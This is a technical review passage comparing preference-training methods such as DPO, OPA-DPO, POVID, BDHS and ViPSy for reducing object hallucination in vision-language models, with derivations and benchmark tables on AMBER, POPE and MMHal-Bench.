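Yang and colleagues call a response $y$ on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)>\epsilon$. (In reinforcement learning the term usually covers only responses sampled from the current version of the model.) The threshold is awkward to apply to whole responses because a response's probability shrinks with its length. If a model gives each token of a 100-token description a probability of 0.7, the whole description has a probability of about $3\times10^{-16}$, even if the model wrote it. They therefore average the log-probability over tokens in their measurements.

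Their argument concerns the KL divergence, the measure of distance in the objective from which DPO derives:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the trained model gives a response positive probability while the reference model's probability for it approaches zero, that response's term grows without limit. By this argument, DPO can never learn a strictly off-policy preferred response.

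"Never" is too strong, because a language model does not output probabilities of exactly zero and the penalty grows only logarithmically as the reference probability shrinks. If the reference gives a response a probability of $e^{-100}$ and training raises it to 1%, the response adds about 0.95 to the divergence. With $\beta=0.1$, the resulting penalty in the objective is less than 0.1.

Their argument from the gradient is better. The log-probability of a very unlikely response can rise a lot. If it goes from −200 to −170 while the rejected response's log-probability stays the same, $z$ reaches 3 and the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The pair then has little effect on training, even though the model still almost never writes the response.

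### Injection, recognition and self-evolution

Yang and colleagues use this idea to sort existing methods into three classes:

- **Hallucination injection**, as in POVID and HALVA, edits errors into a correct answer. Their objection is that the errors do not come from the model.
- **Hallucination recognition**, as in RLHF-V and HA-DPO, has people or a strong model correct the trained model's own answers. The corrected answer is often off-policy, and it is the preferred response.
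- **Self-evolution** has the model write both answers and a stronger model choose between them. Both answers are on-policy, but both may contain the same hallucination, so the method needs a lot of data.

They report that self-evolution does much better than the other classes, and they attribute this to its on-policy pairs. However, their only example of self-evolution is RLAIF-V, which also differs from the other methods in its judge, data and use of several rounds.

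The KL argument does not apply to injection, because it is about preferred responses and only POVID's rejected responses are off-policy. By their own account, a dataset answer counts as on-policy if the model saw it in earlier supervised training, as it did the LLaVA-Instruct answers that POVID uses as preferred responses. Their case against injection rests on a separate claim, that raising the probability of the correct answer does little to reduce the model's own errors. Their experiments do not test that claim.

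### Moving the model towards the data

OPA-DPO keeps the expert corrections and changes the model so that they become probable:

1. LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 prompts.
2. GPT-4V corrects each answer sentence by sentence, changing as little as possible.
3. Supervised training on the corrected answers and the dataset's answers makes both more probable.
4. DPO starts from the resulting model and uses it as the reference. The corrected and dataset answers are preferred, and LLaVA's original answer is rejected.

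The researchers call step 3 on-policy alignment. To check its effect, they measured the average log-probability of the tokens in 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. DPO without step 3 hardly changed the distribution, while the full procedure clearly shifted it upward.

They also measured KL divergence on the same answers. In the next table, "average" is the mean over token positions and "largest" is the value at the position where the two models differ most. Both are averaged over the 200 answers.

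| Models compared | 7B, average | 7B, largest | 13B, average | 13B, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and DPO alone | 0.039 | 0.396 | 0.044 | 0.421 |
| Original and supervised training alone | 0.276 | 1.839 | 0.174 | 1.364 |
| Supervised training alone and both stages | 0.025 | 0.161 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Original and both stages | 0.371 | 2.288 | 0.261 | 1.944 |

DPO changes the model only a little, whichever model it starts from, and most of the change comes from supervised training. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the KL constraint limits DPO. But their DPO stage started with a learning rate of 0.000001, 20 times smaller than the 0.00002 used at the start of their supervised stage, which could explain some of the difference.

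Their ablation has the largest effect. The table shows AMBER's hallucination rate (Hal) and coverage (Cover).

| Training | 7B, Hal | 7B, Cover | 13B, Hal | 13B, Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| Supervised stage only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 54.1 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| Both | 11.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 48.3 |

Adding on-policy alignment to DPO roughly halved the 7B model's hallucination rate, from 22.6 to 11.6. Its coverage stayed the same, so it did not achieve this by naming fewer objects, though the larger model did lose 2 points of coverage. The pattern was the same with half as much data, where the 7B model's rate fell from 26.8 to 15.1.

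However, supervised training alone did about as well as DPO alone at 7B, so the ablation compares two useful stages with one. If each stage removed only its own share of the hallucinations, the combination would reach 15.1 at 7B and 18.5 at 13B. The actual results are better, which suggests that the supervised stage helps DPO learn. A stronger test would replace step 3 with supervised training on a different set of good answers, which would improve the model without making these preferred responses more probable.

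Yu and colleagues tested the preferred side more directly by keeping the model's own hallucinated answers as the rejected responses and changing only the preferred ones. When the preferred responses were the model's own verified answers, 13.7% of Object HalBench responses contained a hallucination, compared with 24.3% when they were the dataset's answers. This supports the on-policy view of preferred responses, but using the dataset's answers also meant that the two answers in each pair came from different sources, so the model could learn to tell them apart by source instead of by hallucination.

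A smaller result from Amirloo and colleagues suggests the same. They built two sets of 5,000 pairs with injected errors, one using preferred responses from LLaVA-1.5 and the other from GPT-4V. Training on the weaker model's answers gave LLaVA-1.6 slightly higher scores on POPE (87.5 against 86.8) and LLaVA-Bench (88.6 against 86.8). The two sets were level on the image-judged MMHal-Bench.

### A proof about dominant errors

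Yu and colleagues also claim to prove that a model's dominant errors stay dominant after off-policy training. They consider a position in a text where a false token $h$ is the most probable next token, and a training step on some token $z$. They claim that this step never shrinks the probability gap between $h$ and any correct token $c$ other than $z$.

The proof has a sign error in its last step. The expression for the new gap is the old gap minus a quantity already shown to be zero or more, so the gap shrinks or stays the same. The weaker conclusion that $h$ stays above $c$ still holds for small steps. Training lowers the score of $h$ faster than that of $c$, but the difference in speed shrinks to zero as the scores become equal, so they never cross.

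Even under the corrected result, training can fix the error completely, because the result does not cover $z$ itself. Suppose a model is shown a photograph of two dogs and gives "3" a probability of 0.60, "2" a probability of 0.30 and "two" a probability of 0.10. Under the proof's assumptions, two large training steps on "two" change these to 0.25, 0.19 and 0.56. "3" is still more probable than "2", as the result predicts, but the model now gives the right answer.

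The proof also models ordinary supervised training, which only raises the probability of $z$. It contains no rejected response, so it cannot show whether the rejected response has to be on-policy.

### When the rejected response is improbable

In this example, the preferred and rejected responses differ by only one word. Both begin "Beside the carrots stands a", and the correct next word is "kettle". The model wrongly writes "toaster" 40% of the time. An editor who does not know this puts "lantern" in the rejected response, a word to which the model gives a probability of 0.0001.

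A model computes a score for every word, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them. The normalizing term is the same for all words at one position, so it cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another:

$$\log p(\text{kettle})-\log p(\text{lantern})=s_{\text{kettle}}-s_{\text{lantern}}$$

DPO's gradient therefore raises the score of "kettle" and lowers the score of "lantern", but it does not directly change the score of "toaster". Suppressing "lantern" does not help either, since its probability is only 0.0001 and lowering it can free at most that much for other words. The probability of "toaster" falls only to the extent that the probability of "kettle" rises.

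How much "kettle" gains depends on how the model's parameters respond. The table compares a case where only the rejected word's score moves with one where both scores move by equal amounts in opposite directions. In every trained row the scores have moved apart by 6, so with $\beta=0.1$ the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.437. The middle columns give log-probabilities.

| Rejected word | What moves | "kettle" | "toaster" | "lantern" | Chance of writing "toaster" |
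|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | −0.69 | −0.92 | −9.21 | 40% |
| "lantern" (injected) | Rejected word only | −0.69 | −0.92 | −15.21 | 40% |
| "toaster" (self-made) | Rejected word only | −0.18 | −6.41 | −8.70 | 0.2% |
| "lantern" (injected) | Both equally | −0.05 | −3.27 | −14.57 | 3.8% |
| "toaster" (self-made) | Both equally | −0.01 | −6.24 | −11.53 | 0.2% |

In the "lantern" row where only the rejected word's score changes, the loss improves as much as in any other row, but the model's descriptions do not change. When both scores change, the injected error works reasonably well because the score for "kettle" rises relative to every other word. Errors the model makes itself work in both cases.

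Real training probably lies somewhere between the two. In Pi and colleagues' training run, most of the movement was in the rejected responses, which is closer to the unfavourable case. But they measured whole responses, and a single word may behave differently.

In longer answers, a rejected response may contain both an improbable phrase and one of the model's habitual errors. Training can lower the log-probability of the improbable phrase almost indefinitely with no visible effect, and this drop counts towards $z$. Once $z$ reaches 30, the weight of the whole pair is below 0.05, so training does little to correct the habitual error.

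Amirloo and colleagues saw something like this in side experiments. They used a less capable language model to corrupt the answers and added obvious tags, such as a closing sentence stating that the response was factually incorrect. Performance dropped as the corruptions became less realistic, though they give no figures. A tag is also a textual shortcut, so the drop has at least two possible causes.

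An injected error can still be useful if the model already tends to make it. In Lu and colleagues' data, the objects that LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated were often ones that commonly appear alongside the real objects, so an editor who inserts such an object will often pick an error that the model already makes. The derivation depends on the probability the model assigns to the false words, whoever wrote them. A developer can measure this by running the model once over the rejected response, with the clean image as input, to get the log-probability of every token.

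### Experiments that change only the rejected response

A fair test of rejected responses keeps the images, prompts and preferred responses fixed and changes only the source of the errors. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* comes close to this with video captions. Its method, SANTA, has the model caption a video while a program blocks the objects and actions in the correct caption, along with their synonyms and broader terms. At each step, the model picks the most probable word still allowed. For a surfing video, the resulting caption mentioned a heap of sand.

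These captions come from the model, but they are not necessarily on-policy. If the model is almost certain that it sees a surfer, even the best permitted alternative may have a tiny probability. This method also can't guarantee that a caption contains an error if the correct caption is incomplete.

SANTA's captions worked better than GPT-4o's edited ones, but the paper shows the size of the gap only in a chart. Removing the hallucinated captions lowered the average object score from 37.9 to 37.0 and the action score from 30.0 to 29.9, so unless GPT-4o's captions were worse than none, the choice of source changed each score by less than one point. SANTA uses a contrastive loss, so neither the KL argument nor the derivation above applies to it directly.

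In the closest test with DPO, Amirloo and colleagues took 5,000 POVID examples, kept the preferred responses, and replaced GPT-4V's edited answers with BDHS answers, which LLaVA-1.6 completes with most of the image hidden.

| Rejected responses | POPE | MMHal-Bench, image-judged | LLaVA-Bench | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4V's edits | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8 |
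| BDHS, made before training | 88.8 | 2.71 | 86.3 | 75.6 |
| BDHS, made during training | 88.8 | 2.99 | 85.0 | 74.1 |

Using the model's own errors as rejected responses improved open-ended answers and coverage, and slightly improved POPE scores. On MMHal-Bench, judged with the image, GPT-4V's edits did better than BDHS answers generated before training and about as well as those generated during it. These results moderately support using self-made errors, but the support for on-policy errors is weaker because the model made these errors with most of the picture missing and might give them a low probability when it has the whole picture.

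In another of their swaps, none of the errors came from the model being trained. Replacing VLFeedback's lower-ranked answers with GPT-4's corruptions of the preferred responses raised the image-judged MMHal-Bench score from 3.00 to 3.33 and LLaVA-Bench from 83.1 to 86.7. POPE fell slightly, and MM-Vet fell from 43.2 to 38.0. The close match between the preferred and rejected answers seems to have helped reduce hallucination even though an outside model wrote the errors.

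One earlier result goes against the on-policy view. In Pi and colleagues' experiment, LLaVA's answers to undamaged images were the most on-policy rejected responses available, yet they helped much less than answers to damaged images, probably because many of the answers to undamaged images were correct. Sampled answers need to be judged before they can serve as rejected responses, and that experiment did not judge them.

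### How pairs go stale

On-policy data do not stay on-policy during training, because each step changes the model while a fixed dataset still reflects the model that generated it. Amirloo and colleagues point out that this happens even when developers build the dataset with the same model they are training.

In the kettle example, suppose that "microwave" has a probability of 8% before training. After training on a pair with "toaster" as the rejected word, in the case where only the rejected word moves, "toaster" falls to 0.2%. The probability it loses goes to the remaining words in proportion to their probabilities, so "kettle" rises to 83% and "microwave" to 13%. "Microwave" is now the model's most common error, and the dataset may contain nothing about it.

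OPA-DPO has a version of this problem. LLaVA writes the rejected responses in step 1, before the supervised stage, and the procedure does not collect new ones afterwards. The supervised stage changed the model several times as much as DPO did, as measured by KL divergence. DPO therefore starts with rejected responses from the old model, even though the preferred responses suit the new one.

One remedy is to generate rejected responses during training. POVID does this with noised images. SANTA freezes the model at every training step, generates new hallucinated captions and then updates the model. BDHS can do it too, with the mixed results in the table above. Generating responses during training takes little compute with these methods because they construct the error and need no judge to find it.

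Another remedy is to train in rounds. The developer samples answers from the current model, labels them, trains on them, and samples again. The data become outdated during each round as training changes the model. Yu and colleagues use two rounds. In the first, the preferred response is the dataset's answer and the rejected response is a hallucinated answer from the model. This round mainly serves to lengthen the model's responses. In the second, their classifier chooses both responses from the updated model's answers.

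The response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 55.0% before training, 48.7% after the first round and 13.7% after the second. The second round had fresher data, but it also used verified preferred responses and ran for five epochs instead of one. A version of the second round that kept the fresh rejected responses but used dataset answers as the preferred ones still brought the rate down to 24.3%, so more than half of the round's improvement did not depend on on-policy preferred responses. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from fresh errors and how much from extra training, because no run repeated the second round with the old rejected responses.

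### Online sampling against edited pairs

If on-policy data were the main requirement, sampling both answers from the current model should beat a fixed set of edited pairs. Amirloo and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.6-7B by comparing online and offline DPO on the same images and prompts. In online DPO, the model writes answers during training, and the larger LLaVA-1.6-34B ranks them to form a pair. Offline DPO uses the published pairs.

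They also tried a mixture, which they call Mixed-DPO. For each example, the toss of a coin decides which kind of pair the loss uses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mixed}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\tilde y_w,\tilde y_l)\big],\qquad \alpha\sim\text{Bernoulli}(0.5)$$

Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ come from the published dataset, and $\tilde y_w$ and $\tilde y_l$ are the model's own answers, ranked by the larger model.

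| Prompts and method | POPE | MMHal-Bench, image-judged | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 86.4 | 2.71 | 79.0 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| POVID, offline | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 40.6 | 73.5 |
| POVID, online | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 43.3 | 68.5 |
| POVID, mixed | 88.0 | 3.10 | 82.8 | 42.8 | 74.5 |
| RLHF-V, offline | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 37.2 | 64.3 |
| RLHF-V, online | 85.4 | 3.27 | 79.7 | 41.0 | 68.1 |
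| RLHF-V, mixed | 85.6 | 3.16 | 78.5 | 41.1 | 67.8 |

On POVID's prompts, offline training on injected errors did better than online training on the measures closest to hallucination. It raised POPE by 1.7 points, while online training left POPE unchanged, and it also had the higher image-judged MMHal-Bench score. Online training scored higher on LLaVA-Bench, which tests open-ended answers, and lowered the MM-Vet score much less. The LLaVA-Bench scores are noisy (the same untrained model gets 80.9 in other tables in the paper), but the 4-point gap is probably real.

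Their explanation is that GPT-4V wrote POVID's errors specifically to target hallucination, whereas two samples from the same model may differ only in how well they are written. If both mention a toaster that isn't in the image, ranking them cannot correct the error. Yang and colleagues identify this weakness in self-evolution.

The results of online sampling depend on the judge as well as on the on-policy data. When LLaVA-1.6-7B ranked its own answers, its image-judged MMHal-Bench score was 2.72 and its MM-Vet score was 40.7, compared with 2.94 and 43.3 when the 34B model did the ranking. A more accurate judge might therefore have reversed the result on POVID.

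On RLHF-V's prompts, online sampling matched or beat the offline pairs on every measure in the table. The preferred responses in these offline pairs are off-policy because people corrected them, so the result fits the on-policy argument better than the POVID result does. Length may also partly explain the result, since offline training on RLHF-V lowered coverage from 68.1 to 64.3, which suggests shorter or more cautious answers.

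Mixing offline pairs with online sampling helped when each had a different strength. On POVID's prompts, the mixture kept nearly all of the offline gain on POPE and all of the online gain on LLaVA-Bench, though its MM-Vet score stayed slightly below the untrained model's. On RLHF-V's prompts, where the offline pairs had little to add, the mixture was no better than online sampling alone.

Rejected responses from different sources can also be mixed without the judge. Amirloo and colleagues paired each of 5,000 preferred responses from POVID with two rejected ones, GPT-4V's edit and a BDHS answer that the model wrote during training, and averaged the two losses. This raised the MM-Vet score to 45.5, and coverage was 74.0. On the image-judged MMHal-Bench, however, the mixture scored 2.81, lower than the 2.93 from GPT-4V's edits alone.

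## How the methods compare on faithfulness and other abilities

Papers rarely measure gains from the same baseline score, so it is hard to tell whether injected or self-made errors work better. Before training against hallucination, LLaVA-1.5-7B has an AMBER hallucination rate (the share of descriptions with at least one invented object) of 34.7% to 36.8% across five papers. Its sentence-level CHAIR score ranges from about 51 to 66.8, probably because prompts and length limits differ. Comparisons are safest within one paper's tests, though even there the amount of training data often differs.

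### POVID's ablation and the retests

In their ablation, Zhou and colleagues varied only the rejected responses and kept the model (LLaVA-1.5-7B), the 17,000 source examples and the benchmarks the same. Lower scores are better on CHAIR, and higher scores are better on the other two benchmarks.

| Rejected responses | Sentence-level CHAIR | Object-level CHAIR | POPE | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
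| No preference training | 66.8 | 12.7 | 85.90 | 2.42 |
| GPT-4V's edits | 39.6 | 6.3 | 86.04 | 2.65 |
| Answers from noised images | 50.4 | 9.6 | 85.19 | 2.54 |
| Both | 31.8 | 5.4 | 86.90 | 2.69 |

Training on the edits alone cut sentence-level CHAIR by 41%, and training on the noised images alone cut it by 25%. If the two effects were independent, combining them would give a score of 29.9, close to the measured 31.8. The noised images therefore seem to correct errors that remain after training on the edits. However, the full method introduces the noised images in a fourth epoch, after three epochs on the edits, and a fourth epoch on the edits alone might also have helped.

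Zhou and colleagues also ran DPO on the same model with three other teams' data. Sentence-level CHAIR fell to 56.3 with VLFeedback, 54.0 with the human rankings from LLaVA-RLHF and 44.6 with RLHF-V. They did not match the datasets in size, which ranged from under 6,000 to 80,000 pairs.

In 2025, Yang and colleagues, who developed OPA-DPO, retested POVID's published model and found almost no gain. It lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER only from 34.7% to 34.3%, or four fewer descriptions out of 1,004. Coverage was nearly the same (51.6 and 51.3).

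The choice of benchmark may explain part of the gap. AMBER labels objects beyond CHAIR's 80 kinds, and POVID's training photographs come from MSCOCO, as CHAIR's test photographs do. But the retest also found a small improvement on Object HalBench, which uses MSCOCO and the same 80 kinds of object as CHAIR. The share of responses with a hallucination fell by 5 points (55.7% to 50.7%), compared with 35 points on CHAIR in the original ablation. The length of the descriptions may matter too. Zhou and colleagues' starting score of 66.8 is so high that their prompt probably produced longer descriptions than the retest did, and longer descriptions contain more errors to remove.

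The copy of the model that Yang and colleagues tested could be another cause. Peng and colleagues, who developed SENTINEL, and Nam and Jeong, who developed the newer ViPSy, also use POVID as a baseline. The table gives hallucination rates on AMBER for versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in the three papers, each trained on its own dataset of a different size.

| Model | OPA-DPO paper | SENTINEL paper | ViPSy paper |
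|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.7 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 46.6 | | 46.4 |
| HA-DPO | 35.6 | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| POVID | 34.3 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| RLAIF-V | 16.2 | 15.7 | 15.8 |

The papers agree within about half a point on RLAIF-V and LLaVA-RLHF but disagree by about 5 points on HA-DPO and POVID, so a difference in the benchmark code is unlikely to explain the disagreement. An outdated file, or a mismatch between the base model and the added weights, would produce this pattern, but none of the three papers tests this. The POVID weights must have had some effect in the retest, because Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always gives the same text for the same model, and POVID's scores differ slightly from the untrained model's.

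The last two columns only weakly confirm each other. Their scores for HA-DPO and POVID match to the decimal, although their untrained scores differ by 1.3 points, so one paper may have taken figures from the other. All three papers also come from developers of competing methods. On this evidence, POVID's effect on AMBER is between 0 and 8 points.

### Fewer objects and fewer "yes" answers

Yang and colleagues compared more methods than POVID did, but they copied some rows, including HALVA's and mDPO's, from other papers. The rows below come from their own tests, which all used LLaVA-1.5-7B, greedy decoding and the same benchmarks. The amount of training data differs between methods.

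| Training | Examples | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover | MMHal-Bench | Object HalBench, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.7 | 51.6 | 2.01 | 55.7 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 122,000 | 46.6 | 53.2 | 1.88 | 58.0 |
| HA-DPO | 6,000 | 35.6 | 52.1 | 1.89 | 54.0 |
| POVID | 17,000 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 2.08 | 50.7 |
| RLAIF-V | 16,000 | 16.2 | 50.4 | 3.00 | 16.0 |
| OPA-DPO | 4,800 | 11.6 | 47.9 | 2.83 | 13.0 |

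The two methods that clearly reduced hallucination also lowered coverage. RLAIF-V reduced AMBER's hallucination rate by 18.5 points and coverage by 1.2 points, while OPA-DPO reduced them by 23.1 and 3.7 points. RLAIF-V therefore lost less coverage for each point of reduction in hallucination, and it also did better on MMHal-Bench. OPA-DPO used less than a third of the data, but it required paid corrections from GPT-4V.

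POPE gives a second view of this caution. Yang and colleagues report accuracy $a$ and precision $p$ on its 3,000 adversarial questions, half of which name an object that is in the picture. Write $T$ for the number of correct "yes" answers and $F$ for the number of false ones. The correct answers are then $T+(1500-F)=3000a$, and precision is $T/(T+F)=p$. Solving the two equations gives

$$T=\frac{p\,(3000a-1500)}{2p-1},\qquad F=\frac{1-p}{p}\,T.$$

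The last three columns below follow from this arithmetic, to within an answer or two.

| Training | Accuracy | Precision | "Yes" answers | False "yes" answers | Present objects denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.93 | 89.10 | 1,340 | 146 | 306 |
| POVID | 84.77 | 89.01 | 1,337 | 147 | 310 |
| RLAIF-V | 81.57 | 94.97 | 1,053 | 53 | 500 |
| OPA-DPO, supervised stage only | 82.53 | 95.36 | 1,076 | 50 | 474 |
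| OPA-DPO, both stages | 82.60 | 95.61 | 1,072 | 47 | 475 |

OPA-DPO avoided 99 false "yes" answers but lost 169 correct ones. Its precision improved greatly, mostly because the model became more reluctant to say yes. Nearly all of this change came from supervised training, before DPO used any rejected response. The coverage loss came in the DPO stage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models are slightly conservative and may omit ambiguous details.

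Some of the drop in coverage comes from the rejected-image term in OPA-DPO's loss, which uses copies of the images with 30% of their pixels masked. Without that term, the 7B model covered 50.7% of the objects and hallucinated in 15.4% of its AMBER descriptions. But it also got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence in 15.7% of them, compared with 0.6% with the full loss. POVID's loss has no rejected-image term, so the gap between the two methods reflects their losses as well as their rejected responses.

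### Apple's comparison of public datasets

Amirloo and colleagues at Apple ran the best-controlled comparison of preference data. They trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with DPO on three public datasets, first at full size and then on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs from each. In the table, MMHal-Bench is the image-judged version, coverage uses MSCOCO's labels, and higher is better in every column.

| Dataset | Pairs | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Coverage |
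|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| VLFeedback | 80,000 | 81.8 | 2.99 | 90.6 | 43.9 | 66.7 |
| VLFeedback | 5,000 | 86.3 | 3.00 | 83.1 | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| POVID | 17,000 | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.1 | 40.6 | 73.5 |
| POVID | 5,000 | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 43.4 | 71.8 |
| RLHF-V | 5,700 | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 37.2 | 64.3 |
| RLHF-V | 5,000 | 84.4 | 3.35 | 72.1 | 39.7 | 64.7 |

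Much of the apparent difference between datasets comes from their size. When Amirloo and colleagues cut VLFeedback to 5,000 pairs, its lead on LLaVA-Bench shrank from 9.7 points to 2.2, and it also lost less on POPE. POVID beat VLFeedback on MMHal-Bench when both datasets were used in full, but not when they were the same size.

RLHF-V had the best score on MMHal-Bench but the worst on almost every other measure. Its coverage fell by more than 3 points and its LLaVA-Bench score by about 9, so some of its faithfulness probably came from saying less. POVID's injected errors instead raised coverage, by 3.7 points with 5,000 pairs and 5.4 with all 17,000.

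No dataset improved the MM-Vet score, though Zhou and colleagues had found small gains with all three on LLaVA-1.5. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the pairs lack the specialized knowledge that would help a stronger model on this test. They also observe that larger datasets moved the scores further from the starting point, but VLFeedback's full 80,000 pairs left MM-Vet unchanged. With RLHF-V, adding only 700 pairs lowered the score by another 2.5 points, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of size. The tables have no error ranges, so differences of a point or two on MM-Vet mean little.

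### Ranked answers against corrupted ones

Amirloo and colleagues then used VLFeedback, whose prompts come from nine datasets, to vary one part of the pairs at a time. The runs below all use LLaVA-1.6-7B, DPO and 5,000 pairs. In every row after the ranked pairs, GPT-4 made the rejected response by corrupting the preferred one.

| Pairs | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
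| No training | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| Ranked answers | 86.3 | 3.00 | 83.1 | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| Corrupted answers | 85.6 | 3.33 | 86.7 | 38.0 | 68.7 |
| Corrupted, prompts from LLaVA's own training data | 87.6 | 2.96 | 86.6 | 41.5 | 70.4 |
| Corrupted, preferred answers only from GPT-4V | 86.8 | 3.02 | 86.8 | 40.1 | 69.1 |
| Corrupted, preferred answers only from LLaVA-1.5 | 87.5 | 3.01 | 88.6 | 42.2 | 70.1 |

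A developer who checked only MMHal-Bench would choose the first corrupted set, which reduced general ability the most. All four corrupted sets lowered MM-Vet scores by 1.8 to 6 points, while the ranked answers lowered them by 0.7.

New prompts didn't help much. When the prompts came from data that LLaVA had already trained on, POPE, MM-Vet and coverage were higher than with the nine mixed sources, and only the MMHal-Bench gain was smaller. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that this gain was smaller because the model gave longer answers that mentioned more objects. Using preferred answers from the weaker LLaVA-1.5 didn't hurt results either. But GPT-4V had ranked those answers best of the ones sampled for each prompt, so a developer still needs some way to find a model's better answers.

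### Masking, noise and GPT-4V's edits

The next table again compares BDHS with GPT-4V's edits, and adds noised images and combinations of the two sources. Every row uses the same model (LLaVA-1.6-7B) and the same 5,000 POVID examples, and only the rejected responses differ. In the lower half, each preferred response has two rejected ones.

| Rejected responses | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Coverage |
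|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4V's edits | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 43.4 | 71.8 |
| BDHS, noised image | 88.6 | 2.48 | 84.5 | 41.4 | 75.2 |
| BDHS, masked image | 88.8 | 2.71 | 86.3 | 43.4 | 75.6 |
| BDHS, masked image, during training | 88.8 | 2.99 | 85.0 | 43.1 | 74.1 |
| **GPT-4V's edits combined with:** | | | | | |
| POVID's token-by-token answers | 88.3 | 2.64 | 80.2 | 41.3 | 69.4 |
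| BDHS, noised image | 88.6 | 2.45 | 84.4 | 44.0 | 75.1 |
| BDHS, masked image | 88.6 | 2.72 | 85.4 | 43.3 | 75.1 |
| BDHS, masked image, during training | 88.4 | 2.81 | 84.0 | 45.5 | 74.0 |

The two offline BDHS rows both use guided completion and differ only in whether masking or noise limits the model's view of the image. Masking and noise gave nearly the same POPE score and coverage, but masking did better on MMHal-Bench, LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet, probably because noised images led the model to comment on blur.

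BDHS raised coverage by 6 to 7.5 points, about twice the gain from GPT-4V's edits, but judged hallucination clearly fell only when the answers came from the current model during training. Higher coverage alone is useful to a reader who wants a full description, but not to one who needs every statement to be true.

POPE scores barely distinguish these methods, since every trained model in the table scores between 88.2 and 88.8. Amirloo and colleagues reviewed 100 answers that POPE had marked wrong and found incorrect or disputable labels in as many as a fifth of them. At 88% accuracy, a fifth of the errors is 2.4 points, which is more than the gap between most pairs of methods. They call for re-annotating the benchmark.

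The choice of loss also matters. One experiment used POVID's 17,000 pairs and the same model to compare DPO with IPO, which pulls the gap between the two responses towards a fixed target, and SLiC, which stops widening the gap once it reaches a set margin.

| Loss | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 40.6 | 73.5 |
| IPO | 87.6 | 3.11 | 82.3 | 44.0 | 69.8 |
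| SLiC | 88.3 | 3.15 | 82.0 | 41.5 | 74.3 |

With POVID's data, DPO lowered the MM-Vet score, while IPO preserved it but lost much of the coverage gain. The loss of general ability is therefore partly due to DPO.

### Vision-driven Preference Synthesis

ViPSy (Vision-driven Preference Synthesis, June 2026) is designed to produce preference pairs close to what the model would write anyway. The model in training captions a photograph eight times, an image generator makes a new image from each caption, and a larger vision-language model lists the objects that recur in the photograph and the generated images. With this list as a hint, the model in training describes the photograph eight more times, and the larger model picks the best- and worst-grounded descriptions as the preferred and rejected responses. DPO then trains the model on this pair with only the photograph and the prompt as input,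 so the model doesn't need the hint afterwards.

Nam and Jeong compared ViPSy with earlier methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They tested all the methods on the same benchmarks without randomness in decoding, but the training sets differed in size (ViPSy's had 7,000 pairs). HallusionBench consists of yes-or-no questions about images such as charts, maps and optical illusions. MMStar tests general visual reasoning, and CV-Bench tests counting, position and depth. Lower is better in the first two columns and higher in the rest.

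| Training | Object HalBench, responses | AMBER Hal | HallusionBench | MMStar | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 36.8 | 46.8 | 33.4 | 61.9 |
| POVID | 31.6 | 28.7 | 46.5 | 33.6 | 62.6 |
| TPR | 11.0 | 20.4 | 39.8 | 33.2 | 63.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 8.6 | 15.8 | 35.1 | 34.0 | 42.4 |
| OPA-DPO | 8.6 | 13.7 | 47.9 | 32.8 | 59.5 |
| SENTINEL | 5.3 | 13.6 | 47.6 | 33.6 | 61.9 |
| ViPSy | 4.0 | 9.6 | 48.1 | 35.4 | 64.4 |

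ViPSy leads in every column, but some of the margins are small. The paper reports a 24.5% advantage over SENTINEL on Object HalBench, which is a difference of four descriptions out of 300. The AMBER gap is more reliable, since it is about 40 descriptions out of 1,004 and ViPSy's rate averaged 9.7 over five runs with a standard deviation of 1.5.

The comparison has no coverage figures, so part of the fall could come from shorter descriptions. The gains on MMStar and CV-Bench make it unlikely that the model became worse at using the picture, but neither test asks for a description. ViPSy's training also updates the vision encoder, and Nam and Jeong do not report a run with the encoder frozen.

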